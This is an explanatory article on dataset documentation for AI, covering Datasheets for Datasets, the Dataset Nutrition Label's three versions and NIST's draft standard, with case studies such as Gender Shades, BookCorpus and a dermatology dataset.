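# Datasheets for Datasets, Dataset Nutrition Labels and NIST's guidance on AI dataset documentation

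## What dataset documentation is and why it was proposed

Dataset documentation describes what a dataset used to build or test artificial intelligence (AI) contains, how its makers put it together, which uses suit it and who maintains it. Before 2018, the AI field had no standard way to document datasets. In the spring of that year, one group of researchers proposed the datasheet and another proposed the Dataset Nutrition Label (the Label). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed with guidance between 2023 and 2026.

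### Datasets and what their files lack

A dataset is a "collection of data with a shared format", in the definition that Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, take from an international standard. One example given there is a set of close-up flower photographs, all 256 pixels square. Each photograph is an instance, the general word for one item in a dataset, whether an image, a review or a row in a table. An annotation is a value that someone attaches to an instance, here perhaps the name of the flower. (Most practitioners say "label", which invites confusion with the Nutrition Label.)

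Suppose a developer wants software that names flowers. In machine learning, the developer runs a program on photographs annotated with the flowers' names instead of writing rules about petals. The program produces an answer for each photograph, compares it with the annotation and adjusts many numbers until the answers and annotations mostly agree. The saved result is the model. Ciston (2025), in a field guide for people who work with such datasets, likens the process to schooling, in which the training data are the study guide, the validation data are practice tests along the way, and the testing data are the final exam, which must be new to the model. The test score describes performance only on the instances tested. If the training and testing data come from the same narrow source, a model can score well and still fail on the flowers in somebody's garden.

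A dataset's creator is the person or organisation that collects, assembles or annotates it, and a consumer is whoever chooses it and trains or evaluates a model on it. The consumer may never meet the creator and may have little more than the files to work from. Tables are usually stored as .csv files, which are plain text with commas between the values. In *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018) considered the format's biggest drawback to be the lack of any accompanying description of how to interpret the data. For example, a column headed "sex" that holds the letters F and M looks the same whether each person ticked a box, a clerk copied the letter from a passport, or an annotator guessed it from a photograph. Similarly, a blank cell can mean that somebody tried to get a value and could not, or that nobody ever tried.

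Consumers find it just as hard to see whom the data represent. A folder of face photographs does not show whether the people are celebrities, students or people under arrest, or whether they agreed to be included, though the creator knew. The purpose of the data is lost too. Ciston mentions software that used historical crime records to identify likely future offenders. Such records show what the police wrote down rather than who will offend next, but a consumer who sees them as rows and columns has no particular reason to think about the difference.

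Closer inspection helps only so far because, as Ciston points out, many datasets are far too large for anyone to check by hand. In an anonymous online survey by Holland and colleagues, 47% of respondents reported doing some analysis of their data before building a model, and 74% said their organisation had no explicit best practices for it. The survey is thin evidence because the people who ran it were also proposing a remedy, but Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) described a similar gap in *Datasheets for Datasets*. Database researchers had long studied provenance, which covers where data came from and what people did to it on the way into the dataset, but the subject rarely came up in machine learning.

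### Gender Shades and what followed

The best-known case of a poorly understood dataset comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) studied commercial software that classifies photographed faces as male or female. They first examined two benchmarks, which are shared datasets on which developers compare their systems. To find out whom these represented, one of the researchers had to rate each subject's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point classification that dermatologists use. Lighter-skinned people made up 86.2% of Adience and 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark whose makers had aimed for geographic diversity.

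Buolamwini and Gebru then built a more balanced test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and ran three companies' classifiers on it. The classifiers got up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women wrong, compared with at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Overall accuracy can hide a failure of that size. If a classifier got a third of the darker-skinned faces in Adience wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by less than five percentage points. Buolamwini and Gebru had the same concern about Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of celebrity faces that an earlier estimate put at 77.5% male and 83.5% White. One face recognition system had scored 97.35% on it, with no breakdown by race or sex. They also found that the companies they audited supplied no documentation saying whether "male" and "female" in their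 products meant gender identity or biological sex.

The cause of the gap is less certain than the gap itself. The audit measured the output of finished products and did not examine the data behind them, so the link between unbalanced training data and unequal errors is an inference. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tested part of it by altering the skin tone of a face while holding every other feature fixed. This had minimal effect on the classifier's output, and hair seemed to matter more. The result is evidence against skin tone alone as the explanation, but unbalanced data could still be the cause, since a training set with few African women will also have few of their hairstyles.

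The 2018 figures are out of date. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), which examines the same question in image generators, describes a follow-up audit that found the companies named in Gender Shades had updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. Problems have lasted longer in face recognition, a separate task in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) tested the program that British police use to search about 19 million custody images. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results says that in some circumstances the program was more likely to return the wrong people from certain demographic groups, and that the government has procured a replacement. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports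 that, at a lower setting of the software, the false-positive rates were 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken face recognition matches, as of March 2026. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that demographic disparities were still present in NIST's face recognition tests in September 2026. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* separates two kinds of error. A failure to match two photographs of one person often comes from poor photography, such as under-exposure of dark skin. False matches between different people vary by group even when the pictures are good, and NIST lists under-representation in the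 training images as one possible cause. A developer can act on that possibility only by knowing who is in the training images.

### What documentation is for

Gebru and colleagues cite Gender Shades, which Timnit Gebru also co-wrote, among their reasons for proposing datasheets. They intended datasheets mainly for dataset creators and consumers. They want creators to think about the assumptions and risks built into a dataset, ideally before collecting any data, while plans can still change, so they oppose automating the documentation. Consumers need enough information to choose a suitable dataset and avoid misusing it by accident.

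Documentation also matters to policy makers, journalists, people whose data is in a dataset and people affected by a model's decisions. They can use it to hold those responsible to account, and a German case shows what they have to do when it is missing. Since 2017 the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used accent-recognition software on asylum seekers without disclosing the datasets behind it. By 2019 the office had used the software in 9,883 cases, and the error rate was 20%. Ciston describes how a sound artist, Pedro Oliveira, traced the probable source to two collections of Arabic telephone conversations from the University of Pennsylvania. Outsiders should not need such an investigation to learn whose Arabic is used as the software's standard.

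Gebru and colleagues add reproducibility as a secondary aim. Researchers who cannot access a dataset, perhaps because it is confidential, could use a good description of it to build one with similar characteristics and check whether a published result holds up.

One document probably cannot do all of this well, and Amironesei and Dunietz draw a distinction that helps to show why. Some effects of documentation come from writing it and would occur even if the organisation threw the document away before release. Others come from people reading it. The creator's reflection is an effect of writing, and long, open questions that force someone to write in full sentences encourage it. A consumer comparing twenty candidate datasets gets nothing from that reflection itself. That reader wants a page or less, with the same items in the same order every time, and preferably a version that software can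 search.

In Amironesei and Dunietz's scheme, accountability depends on both. It requires a record of who decided what and which risks they chose to accept, which may be the details an organisation is least keen to publish. Full disclosure can also expose personal information or trade secrets, or help an attacker. Amironesei and Dunietz accept that public documentation will usually be less complete than what an organisation keeps for itself or gives to a regulator. Reproduction needs procedural detail (sampling, filtering, the wording of instructions to annotators) that most other readers will skip.

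Documentation also has limits that no format can remove. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that creators cannot foresee every use of a dataset. Finding unwanted bias also often requires demographic annotations that creators do not have and may be unable to collect for privacy reasons. Skin type was one such missing annotation in the face benchmarks. A form with a field for it would have usefully drawn attention to the omission, but someone would still have had to add the annotations.

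### Three models and what they borrow

Datasheets come from electronics, where every component on sale, even the cheapest, has a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended usage, so that an engineer can judge whether it will work in a circuit. Gebru and colleagues posted the first draft of their proposal to adapt the idea to datasets on 23 March 2018 and revised it over roughly two years. Their datasheet is a set of questions for a dataset's creator, ranging from why the dataset was made to how it will be maintained. It keeps the principles that the maker should supply the information and that no product is too simple to need it, but it relies less on measurement. An engineer can test a resistor against the figure on its sheet, whereas many answers in a dataset's datasheet are prose that the reader has to take on trust.

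Holland and colleagues, working from a programme at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, published a draft of the Dataset Nutrition Label in May 2018. The Label is a short, standard summary of a dataset's "ingredients", meant to help data specialists judge quickly whether the dataset suits their purpose. They modelled it on the "Nutrition Facts" panel, which a US law of 1990 made compulsory on many foods, and they cite self-reported survey evidence that such panels change behaviour. In one survey, more than 80% of consumers said they looked at the panel when deciding what to buy. In another, five years after the law, about a third said they had stopped buying some food because of what they read. Unlike a dataset label, the food panel has a legal mandate and an agreed yardstick, the "Daily Value", although Holland and colleagues note that the Daily Value confused people.

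Several similar kinds of documentation appeared at about the same time. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which are qualitative summaries of language datasets that describe the populations the datasets represent. Researchers at Google introduced model cards in 2019 to document trained models in the way that datasheets document datasets. Google also released a data card, a lightweight version of a datasheet, with its Open Images dataset.

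NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) treats documentation as one of the ways an organisation controls risk. In March 2025, NIST began a project to write "zero drafts", which it describes as thorough preliminary texts for standards bodies to develop. It published an outline on documentation, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets*, in September 2025. The initial public draft, by Amironesei and Dunietz, followed in July 2026, with templates for datasets and for models and a comment deadline of 16 September.

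NIST's draft is modelled on management standards, which set out how an organisation should run a process by defining its objectives, giving people the time and money to meet them, and periodically checking whether they have. The draft also takes its vocabulary from these standards, using "should" for advice and "shall" for requirements. The requirements bind only those who choose to claim conformity, which means they have met every "shall" in the text. NIST plans to submit the finished version to the US committee that feeds into the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, where it expects to be one of many contributors. Any resulting standard would also be voluntary.

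## Datasheets for Datasets: fifty questions for the people who make a dataset

The final version of the datasheet by Gebru and colleagues has 50 questions in seven groups. Each group also ends with the prompt "Any other comments?", which is why many people count 57.

Nine of the questions apply only to datasets that relate to people. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read that phrase broadly enough to include any text that people wrote, such as a collection of online posts about engine repair.

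### The seven groups

Gebru and colleagues tie most of the groups to a stage of the work.

| Group | Questions | For data about people only | When the creator deals with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | 0 | No set time |
| Composition | 15 | 3 | Read before collection, answer afterwards |
| Collection process | 11 | 5 | Read before collection, answer afterwards |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and annotation | 3 | 0 | Read before this work, answer afterwards |
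| Uses | 5 | 0 | No set time |
| Distribution | 6 | 0 | Answer before distribution |
| Maintenance | 7 | 1 | Answer before distribution |

Reading the question about consent before collecting photographs gives a creator the chance to ask the people in them. After downloading a million photographs without asking, the creator can only record that nobody asked. Distribution includes sharing the data with another team in the same company, so the questions need answers for internal datasets too.

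*Motivation* covers why the dataset was created, who created it and on whose behalf, and who funded it. A consumer can compare the original purpose with their own and see whether the funder had an interest in the result.

*Composition* is the longest group of questions. The creator explains what an instance represents, how many there are and whether they are a sample of something larger. If so, the creator says whether the sample is representative and how this was checked. The creator also explains why any values are missing, which would settle which of two things a blank cell means, and describes any annotations, known errors and recommended splits between training and testing data. If the dataset consists partly of links to material elsewhere, such as tweets, the consumer needs to know whether an archived copy exists, because the originals may disappear.

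For data about people, the creator states whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, such as by age or gender, and how large each one is. Other questions cover sensitive information and whether anyone could identify individuals from the dataset alone or "in combination with other data". The subpopulation question is weak when the creators have not recorded a trait. If a face dataset has no record of skin type, they can truthfully answer that it does not identify groups by skin type, and the consumer still does not know how many people of each type it includes.

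Under *collection process*, the creator says whether each value was observed directly, reported by the person concerned or inferred from other data. That would tell a consumer whether people reported the values in a "sex" column themselves or someone else guessed them. The creator also describes the sampling method, the dates, any ethical review, who collected the data and what they were paid. If the data relate to people, the creator states whether they were notified, whether they consented and whether they can withdraw consent, and reproduces the exact wording of the notice and consent request. A company can then check whether people who agreed to the use of their data in academic research also agreed to its use in a commercial product.

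The three questions on *preprocessing* cover what the creator did to the raw data, whether the raw data still exist and whether the preprocessing software is available. Gebru and colleagues give the example of text in "bag-of-words" form, which keeps the words of a document but loses their order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" become identical, so the data are useless for translation. A consumer who can get the raw text can process it again and keep the word order.

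The *Uses* section covers what people have already done with the dataset and what other tasks it might suit. The creator also describes anything in the dataset's composition or collection that could lead to unfair treatment or other harm, and what a consumer could do to reduce the risk. The last question is "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" It is probably the most valuable question on the form for a consumer with little time, and one of the hardest to answer well.

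*Distribution* covers licences, fees, export controls and third-party restrictions. These answers let a company's lawyers rule out a dataset before its engineers build on it. *Maintenance* covers who hosts the data, how to reach them, whether a list of corrections exists and what happens to old versions. If old versions disappear, nobody can repeat a published test on the same data. The only maintenance question specific to data about people is about retention. A creator who promised to delete the data after five years, for example, needs a way to make consumers delete their copies too.

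### How two years of testing changed the questions

The draft of March 2018 had 41 questions, also in seven groups. Gebru and colleagues tested them by writing datasheets for Labeled Faces in the Wild and a collection of film reviews. Although this was an easy test, because the creators of both datasets had documented them unusually well, it still revealed gaps, overlaps and unclear wording in the questions.

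Product teams at two large US technology companies gave the questions a more demanding test. Gebru and colleagues helped some of the teams write datasheets, saw where the questions failed, and reworded them to discourage yes-or-no answers. About two-thirds of the final questions still open with a yes-or-no question, usually followed by "If so, please provide a description". Dataset creators therefore usually have to explain their answer only if it is yes.

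The trials also led Gebru and colleagues to split up a group of eight questions headed "Legal & Ethical Considerations", which came last in the draft, because teams were more likely to answer such questions when they came up at the relevant stage of the work. They moved consent to the collection group and offensive content to composition. They also added the group on uses and moved the question of unfair treatment there.

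On lawyers' advice, Gebru and colleagues also removed direct questions about legal compliance, including one on whether the dataset complied with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. They replaced these with factual questions, such as whether people received notice and how they can withdraw consent. An engineer can answer these without making a legal judgement, and a regulator can draw conclusions from the answers. The drawback for the dataset's consumers is that no answer on the form states whether the dataset is lawful to use.

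Gebru and colleagues softened or removed other questions. In the draft, they asked whether a dataset unfairly advantaged or disadvantaged a social group, and how the creator had mitigated this. In the final version, the creator describes the risk and suggests what a consumer might do about it, which shifts part of the work to the consumer. They also removed a question on whether the collection procedure had achieved the dataset's stated purpose, which was one of the few that required creators to judge their own work.

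### What a datasheet uncovered in BookCorpus

Someone other than the creator can also write a datasheet, years later. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, did this for BookCorpus, a collection of free, self-published books from the ebook site Smashwords. Researchers from the University of Toronto and MIT had built it to help a program match film dialogue with sentences in the corresponding books, and had described it in one short paragraph and six summary statistics. Other developers then used it to train more than 30 language models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's early GPT models.

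According to that paragraph, BookCorpus held 11,038 books. The creators no longer distributed the files, but Bandy and Vincent obtained a copy through a security hole in the creators' website and found at most 7,185 different books. Many books appeared under more than one genre, some in five copies, so about 35% of the book files were duplicates. Another 98 files were empty. The creators had set a minimum of 20,000 words per book, but 655 files were shorter, which suggests that many had lost part of their text.

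The books were also a skewed sample of English prose. Romance made up 26.1% of BookCorpus, compared with 16.0% of everything Smashwords listed in April 2021. The comparison is rough because the BookCorpus figure includes duplicates, and the Smashwords list dates from several years later and leaves out adult erotica by default.

Bandy and Vincent found the plainest evidence of a problem in the books' own text, where a sentence saying that the book "may not be redistributed to others for commercial or non-commercial purposes" appeared 111 times. The books' authors had not consented to the use of their work, and at least 406 of the books were no longer free. Bandy and Vincent concluded that distributing BookCorpus had violated the copyright restrictions on many books, though they left it to copyright experts to determine the nature of the violations.

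Bandy and Vincent found the duplicates by comparing file names and then running a standard program that reports differences between files, which anyone with the files could have done years earlier. The datasheet gave them a reason to look. It includes the question "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?", and a well-founded answer requires opening the files. But a creator can still answer without looking, and if the creators of BookCorpus had written a datasheet at the start, they would presumably have entered 11,038 books.

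Bandy and Vincent wrote their datasheet too late to answer some other questions. They had to put "Unknown" for who had collected the books, when, for what pay, and whether the raw data survived. They also couldn't be certain that their copy was the version used to train BERT, although its word and sentence totals matched the published ones exactly. When it came to which tasks BookCorpus should not be used for, they advised general caution and left a fuller answer to future work.

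They also added their own questions, one of which exposes a gap that affects every dataset of web material. Gebru and colleagues ask why people created a dataset but not why others created the material in it. The people who wrote the books in BookCorpus were writing for readers. When a journalist told one of them about the dataset, the writer said "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

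### Datasheets for web-scale text

BookCorpus contains just under a billion words, which is small by current standards. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, assembled 5 billion documents in over 1,000 languages from almost 100 snapshots of the public web. A person looking at one document a second, day and night, would need nearly 160 years to see them all, so any datasheet for such a collection has to rely on software and samples.

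*The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) presents a corpus of 35.8 million German documents, together with a datasheet. The corpus contains about 155 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. It is easier to document than a raw web crawl because 82% of the text is news, mainly from historical newspapers, and cultural works, mainly books, and each of the 41 sources came with an open licence.

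The form works well for some of this. No single answer could describe the licensing of 41 sources, so Gienapp and colleagues gave every document a licence link, the name of its source and text-quality scores. The datasheet then only has to explain what these entries mean. Moving detail from the datasheet to the instances is probably the best way to keep datasheets readable as datasets grow.

Other answers describe procedures where a consumer might want to know what the dataset contains. Bandy and Vincent could count the duplicates in BookCorpus. Gienapp and colleagues removed repeated paragraphs and warn that some duplicates from overlapping sources may remain, but they do not estimate how many. On offensive material, they answer "Potentially yes" and explain that the corpus spans centuries and is too large to moderate fully. That would be true of almost any large collection of old texts,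 so it does not help anyone choose between them. Their processing removed half of the original 71.5 million documents. The paper shows how much of each source survived, but the datasheet gives only the criteria.

The questions about people get the weakest answers. The datasheet ends with "Does the dataset relate to people?" and a sentence acknowledging that the corpus may contain public information about individuals. Gienapp and colleagues give no answers on notice, consent, withdrawal of consent or unsuitable uses. They may have omitted unsuitable uses because they took much of their wording from the 2018 draft, which had no question on that subject, though it did have questions about notice and consent.

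These omissions matter more because many of the writers are presumably still alive. Besides old newspapers, the corpus includes 8.35 million documents from discussions among Wikipedia users and almost a million comments by readers of *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper. The newspaper cooperated in releasing the comments, and Gienapp and colleagues removed personally identifiable information, which reduces the risk to the writers. Neither step shows what the writers agreed to, or whether anyone asked them.

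Gienapp and colleagues argue in their introduction that obtaining consent from authors is infeasible at web scale. If they are right, the consent question has the same answer for every web crawl and cannot help a consumer choose between them. Creators could instead report on the signals that website owners leave for data collectors. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examines two of these signals, terms of service and robots.txt, in collections of images and text from the web. Robots.txt is a file in which the owner lists what automated collectors should leave alone. A creator could state what share of a corpus came from sites with such restrictions. This would record the wishes of the site owners, but not those of the people who posted there.

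Statistics are useful in other parts of a datasheet too. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* describes how Dodge and colleagues documented C4, a large collection of filtered web text. They reported which sites had supplied the text and what kind of material the filters had excluded. A consumer learns more from that than from a statement that the creator removed low-quality pages.

### Free text, no score and no automation

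Free text let Bandy and Vincent give answers such as "Likely no" and explain their reasons, which a checkbox would not have allowed. It also lets dataset creators give answers that commit them to very little, and it makes datasheets slow to compare.

All the questions are optional. Gebru and colleagues call them non-prescriptive, let creators skip those that do not apply, and prefer a partial datasheet to none. This is sensible because datasheets are voluntary, but it also means that Gienapp and colleagues can describe their datasheet as compliant with the recommendation while leaving out consent, and a critic has no rule to cite against them. Datasheets also have no score, so nobody can take a high score as proof that a dataset is safe, but companies and journals have no threshold to demand.

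No one checks the answers, either. Even Bandy and Vincent's careful datasheet contains errors that a checker would have caught. To estimate how many authors contributed to BookCorpus, they multiplied the ratio of authors to free books on Smashwords by 7,815, although they had counted 7,185 unique books. They got about 3,490 authors, but the correct count gives about 3,210. They also reported in one answer that 438 books had acquired a price and in another that 406 had, but gave the same total cost of $1,182.21 in both. These errors don't change their conclusions, but a creator with something to hide would face no more scrutiny than they did.

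Gebru and colleagues borrowed the datasheet from electronics, where sellers are under pressure to provide accurate ones. An engineer would refuse to buy a component without a datasheet, as their draft explained. The seller may also be liable for damage if it has not clearly ruled out the use in which the component failed. Dataset creators feel much less of either pressure. Developers train models on data whose limitations they do not know, and when a model fails, it is hard to trace the failure to a particular dataset.

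*Datasheets for Datasets* opposes automation because creators should reflect as they answer the questions, but its draft suggested an interactive survey that would turn their answers into a finished datasheet. The two positions are compatible because the survey would automate the layout and leave the thinking to the creator.

A blanket refusal to automate is harder to defend. Software is better than people at counting instances and finding identical files, and it is the only practical way to do either at the scale of FineWeb2. But how much the annotators earned, or what an author agreed to, can't be determined from the files. Software should therefore report the facts that are in the data, and the creator should supply those that only the creator knows.

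Some creators will never document their datasets. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, accepts that automated documentation often introduces errors and biases, but argues that even poor documentation is better than none. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) describes one way to have language models extract documentation from existing descriptions. This may help people who use these datasets, but it doesn't prompt the creators to reflect on them.

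Gebru and colleagues concede that datasheets suit some datasets poorly. They recommend a new datasheet for each version of a dataset that changes occasionally, but they offer no solution for one that grows every day. They also point out that a dataset's creators can't foresee every use. The people who built BookCorpus to match novels with films, for example, could hardly have listed training later language models as an unsuitable use.

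Writing a datasheet always takes time, and Gebru and colleagues expect creators to recover some of it because consumers will send them fewer questions. They give no figures for the time spent or saved, although Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun to pilot datasheets in their product teams. They were franker in their 2018 draft about what might put organisations off. Details in a datasheet could cause legal trouble or reveal something useful to a competitor, and some organisations might hold back an imperfect datasheet to "complete" it. A small organisation might find the work especially burdensome, but it could use a datasheet to show that it is more open than its larger rivals.

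### Extensions for particular kinds of data and risk

Gebru and colleagues expected others to adapt their questions and suggested that creators of language datasets add those from Bender and Friedman's data statements. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (2023) adapts the approach to data that researchers collect from online platforms. It has a diagram of the research process, with space to note the errors that can enter at each step, and a set of questions that follows the same order. A manual explains why each question matters, whereas the original datasheet has only a few sentences of explanation at the head of each group of questions.

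Appel proposes four additions on security. In the motivation group, creators would say whether the dataset's purpose makes an attack more likely, as it might in finance or law enforcement. Under preprocessing, they would describe any defences they applied, such as screening for malicious instances. The uses group would include a list of known successful attacks, and the maintenance group would include a question about security updates. One threat is poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The original questions on errors and sources could reveal some tampering, but none of them mentions it.

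Dataset creators may struggle to answer the added security questions. Appel cites interviews by Boenisch and colleagues in which 24% of machine-learning practitioners had not heard of any of four common types of attack, including poisoning. Someone unaware of these attacks might leave the questions blank or, worse, write that there is nothing to report. Full answers are also risky, because a public list of a dataset's defences is useful to attackers. Appel suggests testing the idea inside an organisation by requiring some staff to answer the extra questions, then attacking systems documented with and without them and comparing how many attacks succeed.

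## The Dataset Nutrition Label: a short summary for the people who choose a dataset

The Label is for people choosing a dataset who have no time to read a datasheet for each one they consider. Holland and colleagues published a prototype in 2018, and the Data Nutrition Project, the non-profit that grew out of their work, has since rebuilt it twice. The first version relied heavily on statistics, which later versions replaced with written warnings about particular uses.

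### The seven modules of 2018

The prototype had separate modules, so whoever made a Label could pick the ones that suited the dataset. Only the metadata module was required. Holland and colleagues limited the trial to tables of fewer than 10,000 rows.

| Module | Contents | Manual effort |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | File name, format, size, licence, dates, share of cells missing, short description | High |
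| Provenance | Contact details for the source and the author, version history | High |
| Variables | A description of each column | High |
| Statistics | Averages, most and least frequent values, missing values | Low |
| Pair plots | Charts comparing any two columns | Low |
| Probabilistic model | Artificial data generated from a statistical model of the dataset | Medium |
| Ground truth correlations | Correlations between a column and an outside reference, such as a census | Medium |

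People wrote most of the first three modules, and software calculated the statistics and pair plots from the file. The last two modules needed both people and software, because someone had to decide what to ask or which reference to use before a program could do the calculation.

The choice of modules also affected confidentiality. Holland and colleagues hoped that a Label might one day let outsiders check a dataset for problems when its owner could not release it. But they rated pair plots and the two modelling modules as exposing the most about the underlying data, and those are the modules most likely to reveal a bias. An owner who needed to keep the data confidential would probably leave them out.

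### Dollars for Docs

Holland and colleagues tried the Label on Dollars for Docs, a database from the non-profit newsroom ProPublica. The database lists payments from drug and medical device companies to doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015. A US government agency had released the records, and ProPublica had standardised the names of products and companies. The Label covers 500 rows and 18 columns, with 5.2% of the cells missing.

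The metadata module includes a fact that statistics would not have revealed, which is that one payment can relate to as many as five products and ProPublica gave each product its own row. Anyone who adds up the payments in the full table may therefore count some several times. A consumer cannot tell from the Label whether each row lists the whole payment or a share of it.

The statistics module gives a median payment of $14 and a mean of $134.21, which shows that a few large payments pull up the average. The amount is missing from 9.4% of the rows, with no explanation. The blood thinner Xarelto is the most common product, with 200 rows.

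These figures describe only the 500 rows, which represent the rest of the database poorly. Every row with a recorded year comes from 2014, although the metadata give a range of more than two years, and the rows involve only four manufacturers. A hurried reader could easily assume that Xarelto's lead holds for the whole database.

The pair plot module lets the reader choose two columns and see how they relate. Someone modeling marketing spending might compare the recipient's state with the payment amount, and would find that California and New York stand out. Both states have large populations, and the module doesn't adjust for this, so Holland and colleagues expect the reader to do so before looking for anything unusual.

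The probabilistic module is meant for products with few rows. It uses BayesDB, an MIT program that infers a statistical model of the data and generates artificial records from that model. Holland and colleagues used it to estimate how likely a rarely mentioned drug was to attract payments in each state. They wisely present such results as prompts for further investigation, since the estimate depends more on the model's assumptions when there are fewer real records.

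### Comparing the payments with the census

The ground truth module, the most ambitious of the seven, compares the dataset with an outside source that the user trusts, to look for variables that act as proxies for information the dataset leaves out. For example, a model trained on payment data that doesn't include race could still learn from location, which is often a good proxy for race in the United States.

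Holland and colleagues chose the 2010 US census as that source. The module first adds up the payments in each zip code, a US postal area. It then pairs each total with census figures for the same zip code, such as the proportion of residents who are white. Finally, it calculates the Pearson correlation across all the zip codes:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

xᵢ is the payment total for one zip code, yᵢ is the census figure for that zip code, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The result is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line, −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and near 0 if there is no straight-line relationship. The user can also replace the total with spending per person, since a zip code with more people tends to have more doctors.

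The prototype showed a slight positive correlation between payments and white zip codes, and a slight negative one between payments and rural zip codes. Spending per person followed similar trends. These correlations give a developer reason to check whether a model is using location as a substitute for race. They don't prove that companies favoured white doctors, because the census describes a zip code's residents, who may be quite different from the doctors who work there.

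The calculation also took more preparation than a finished Label suggests. The dataset's 18 columns include the recipient's state but no zip code, so Holland and colleagues must have taken the zip codes from somewhere else. They acknowledge that software could struggle even with a dataset that includes zip codes if the column had an unusual heading, such as "geographic area".

A flawed reference dataset can produce a false correlation. Suppose two zip codes each have 10,000 residents and receive $80,000, or $8 per person. The second has far more Hispanic residents, and the census misses 2,000 of them. Spending there appears to be $10 per person, so the module links Hispanic areas to higher payments. An old reference dataset causes a similar problem if people have since moved. In the prototype, the census data was at least three years older than the payment data. Holland and colleagues suggest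 making Labels for reference datasets too, with space for user comments, which would help a careful reader but would not correct the correlation.

### From statistics to uses

After 2018 the project team asked dataset owners, data scientists and product managers what they thought of the prototype. In *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)*, Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2022) report that practitioners usually come to a dataset with a use in mind and look for problems that would affect that use, rather than browsing general information. Many wanted to deal with flaws in their data but lacked the time, the expertise or a suitable tool. They also pointed out that no fixed Label could suit everyone, because people use the same dataset for many purposes.

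In the second version, released in late 2020, the reader therefore first picks a use case and then a prediction, meaning the specific thing that a model would estimate, and sees the alerts that apply to that combination. In Consumer Reports' *The Data Nutrition Project*, Kasia Chmielinski, a co-founder of the project, describes the Label for a dataset on New York housing, which lists predicting the number of rent-stabilised flats as a possible use. An alert warns that some of the existing counts are estimates, which an average or a correlation would not show, and explains how to find them so that a developer can remove them if necessary.

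Each alert is red if the problem has no known remedy, yellow if it has one, and green if the information needs no action. The Data Nutrition Project's FAQ gives missing data as an example of red and a restrictive licence as an example of yellow, because the user can obey the licence. The colours therefore show whether a problem can be fixed, though a reader might expect them to show how serious it is. A few blank cells, marked red, may hardly matter to a company, but a licence that forbids commercial use, marked yellow, would force it to give up the dataset.

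An overview page adds nine badges for quick comparison. They show, for example, whether the data are about people, whether anyone did an ethical review, who paid for the dataset and how often it changes. A third page has longer descriptions, and most of its questions come from datasheets. Some of the answers automatically produce green notices on the alerts page, but whoever makes the Label has to write the other alerts and choose the use cases.

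Chmielinski and colleagues replaced the quantitative modules with descriptions and said that they would probably bring measurements back later. In the meantime, the Label no longer showed how the values in a column were distributed or how two columns were related. The change made the Label more useful to someone with a particular project, but it also made it depend more on the judgement of whoever wrote the alerts.

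### The third version and its Label Maker

The Data Nutrition Project dates the third version of the Label to 2022. Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project* describes it as a single web page, with an explanation of the Label in a bar at the top and the metadata down the left side. On the right, a use case matrix shows intended and high-risk uses. Below it is a list of "inference risks", which are features of the data that could lead a model to wrong or harmful conclusions. Badges still show the answers to simple questions.

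The project also built the Label Maker, a web tool that has about 60 questions and skips those that do not apply. The datasheet has fewer questions, so although a Label is quicker to read, it may not be quicker to write.

*Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label* (Li, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the tool in use. Li and colleagues made a Label for SLICE-3D, a set of more than 400,000 images of moles and other skin lesions from seven dermatology centres. The images are cropped from full-body photographs and resemble smartphone pictures. Li and colleagues took the answers for the Label from the dataset's published description, its page on the competition site Kaggle, and correspondence with its curators. Two dermatologists reviewed the draft, Li and colleagues revised it, and the Data Nutrition Project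 approved the final version.

That Label recommends the dataset for training software that sorts patients by urgency. It advises against using the data to diagnose rare types of lesion, some of which are missing from the dataset, and against deploying the resulting models on people with darker skin. The second warning is there because nobody recorded the patients' skin tone. A datasheet can leave the consumer to work out how such a gap limits the data's use, whereas the Label gives explicit advice.

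The colours have changed meaning. Green now means "safe", yellow means "risky" and gray means "unknown". The separate "unknown" category is useful because it keeps readers from mistaking an unanswered question for a good result. But "safe" is a stronger word than the evidence usually supports, and readers who learned the colours in 2020 may misread yellow, which then meant that a remedy existed.

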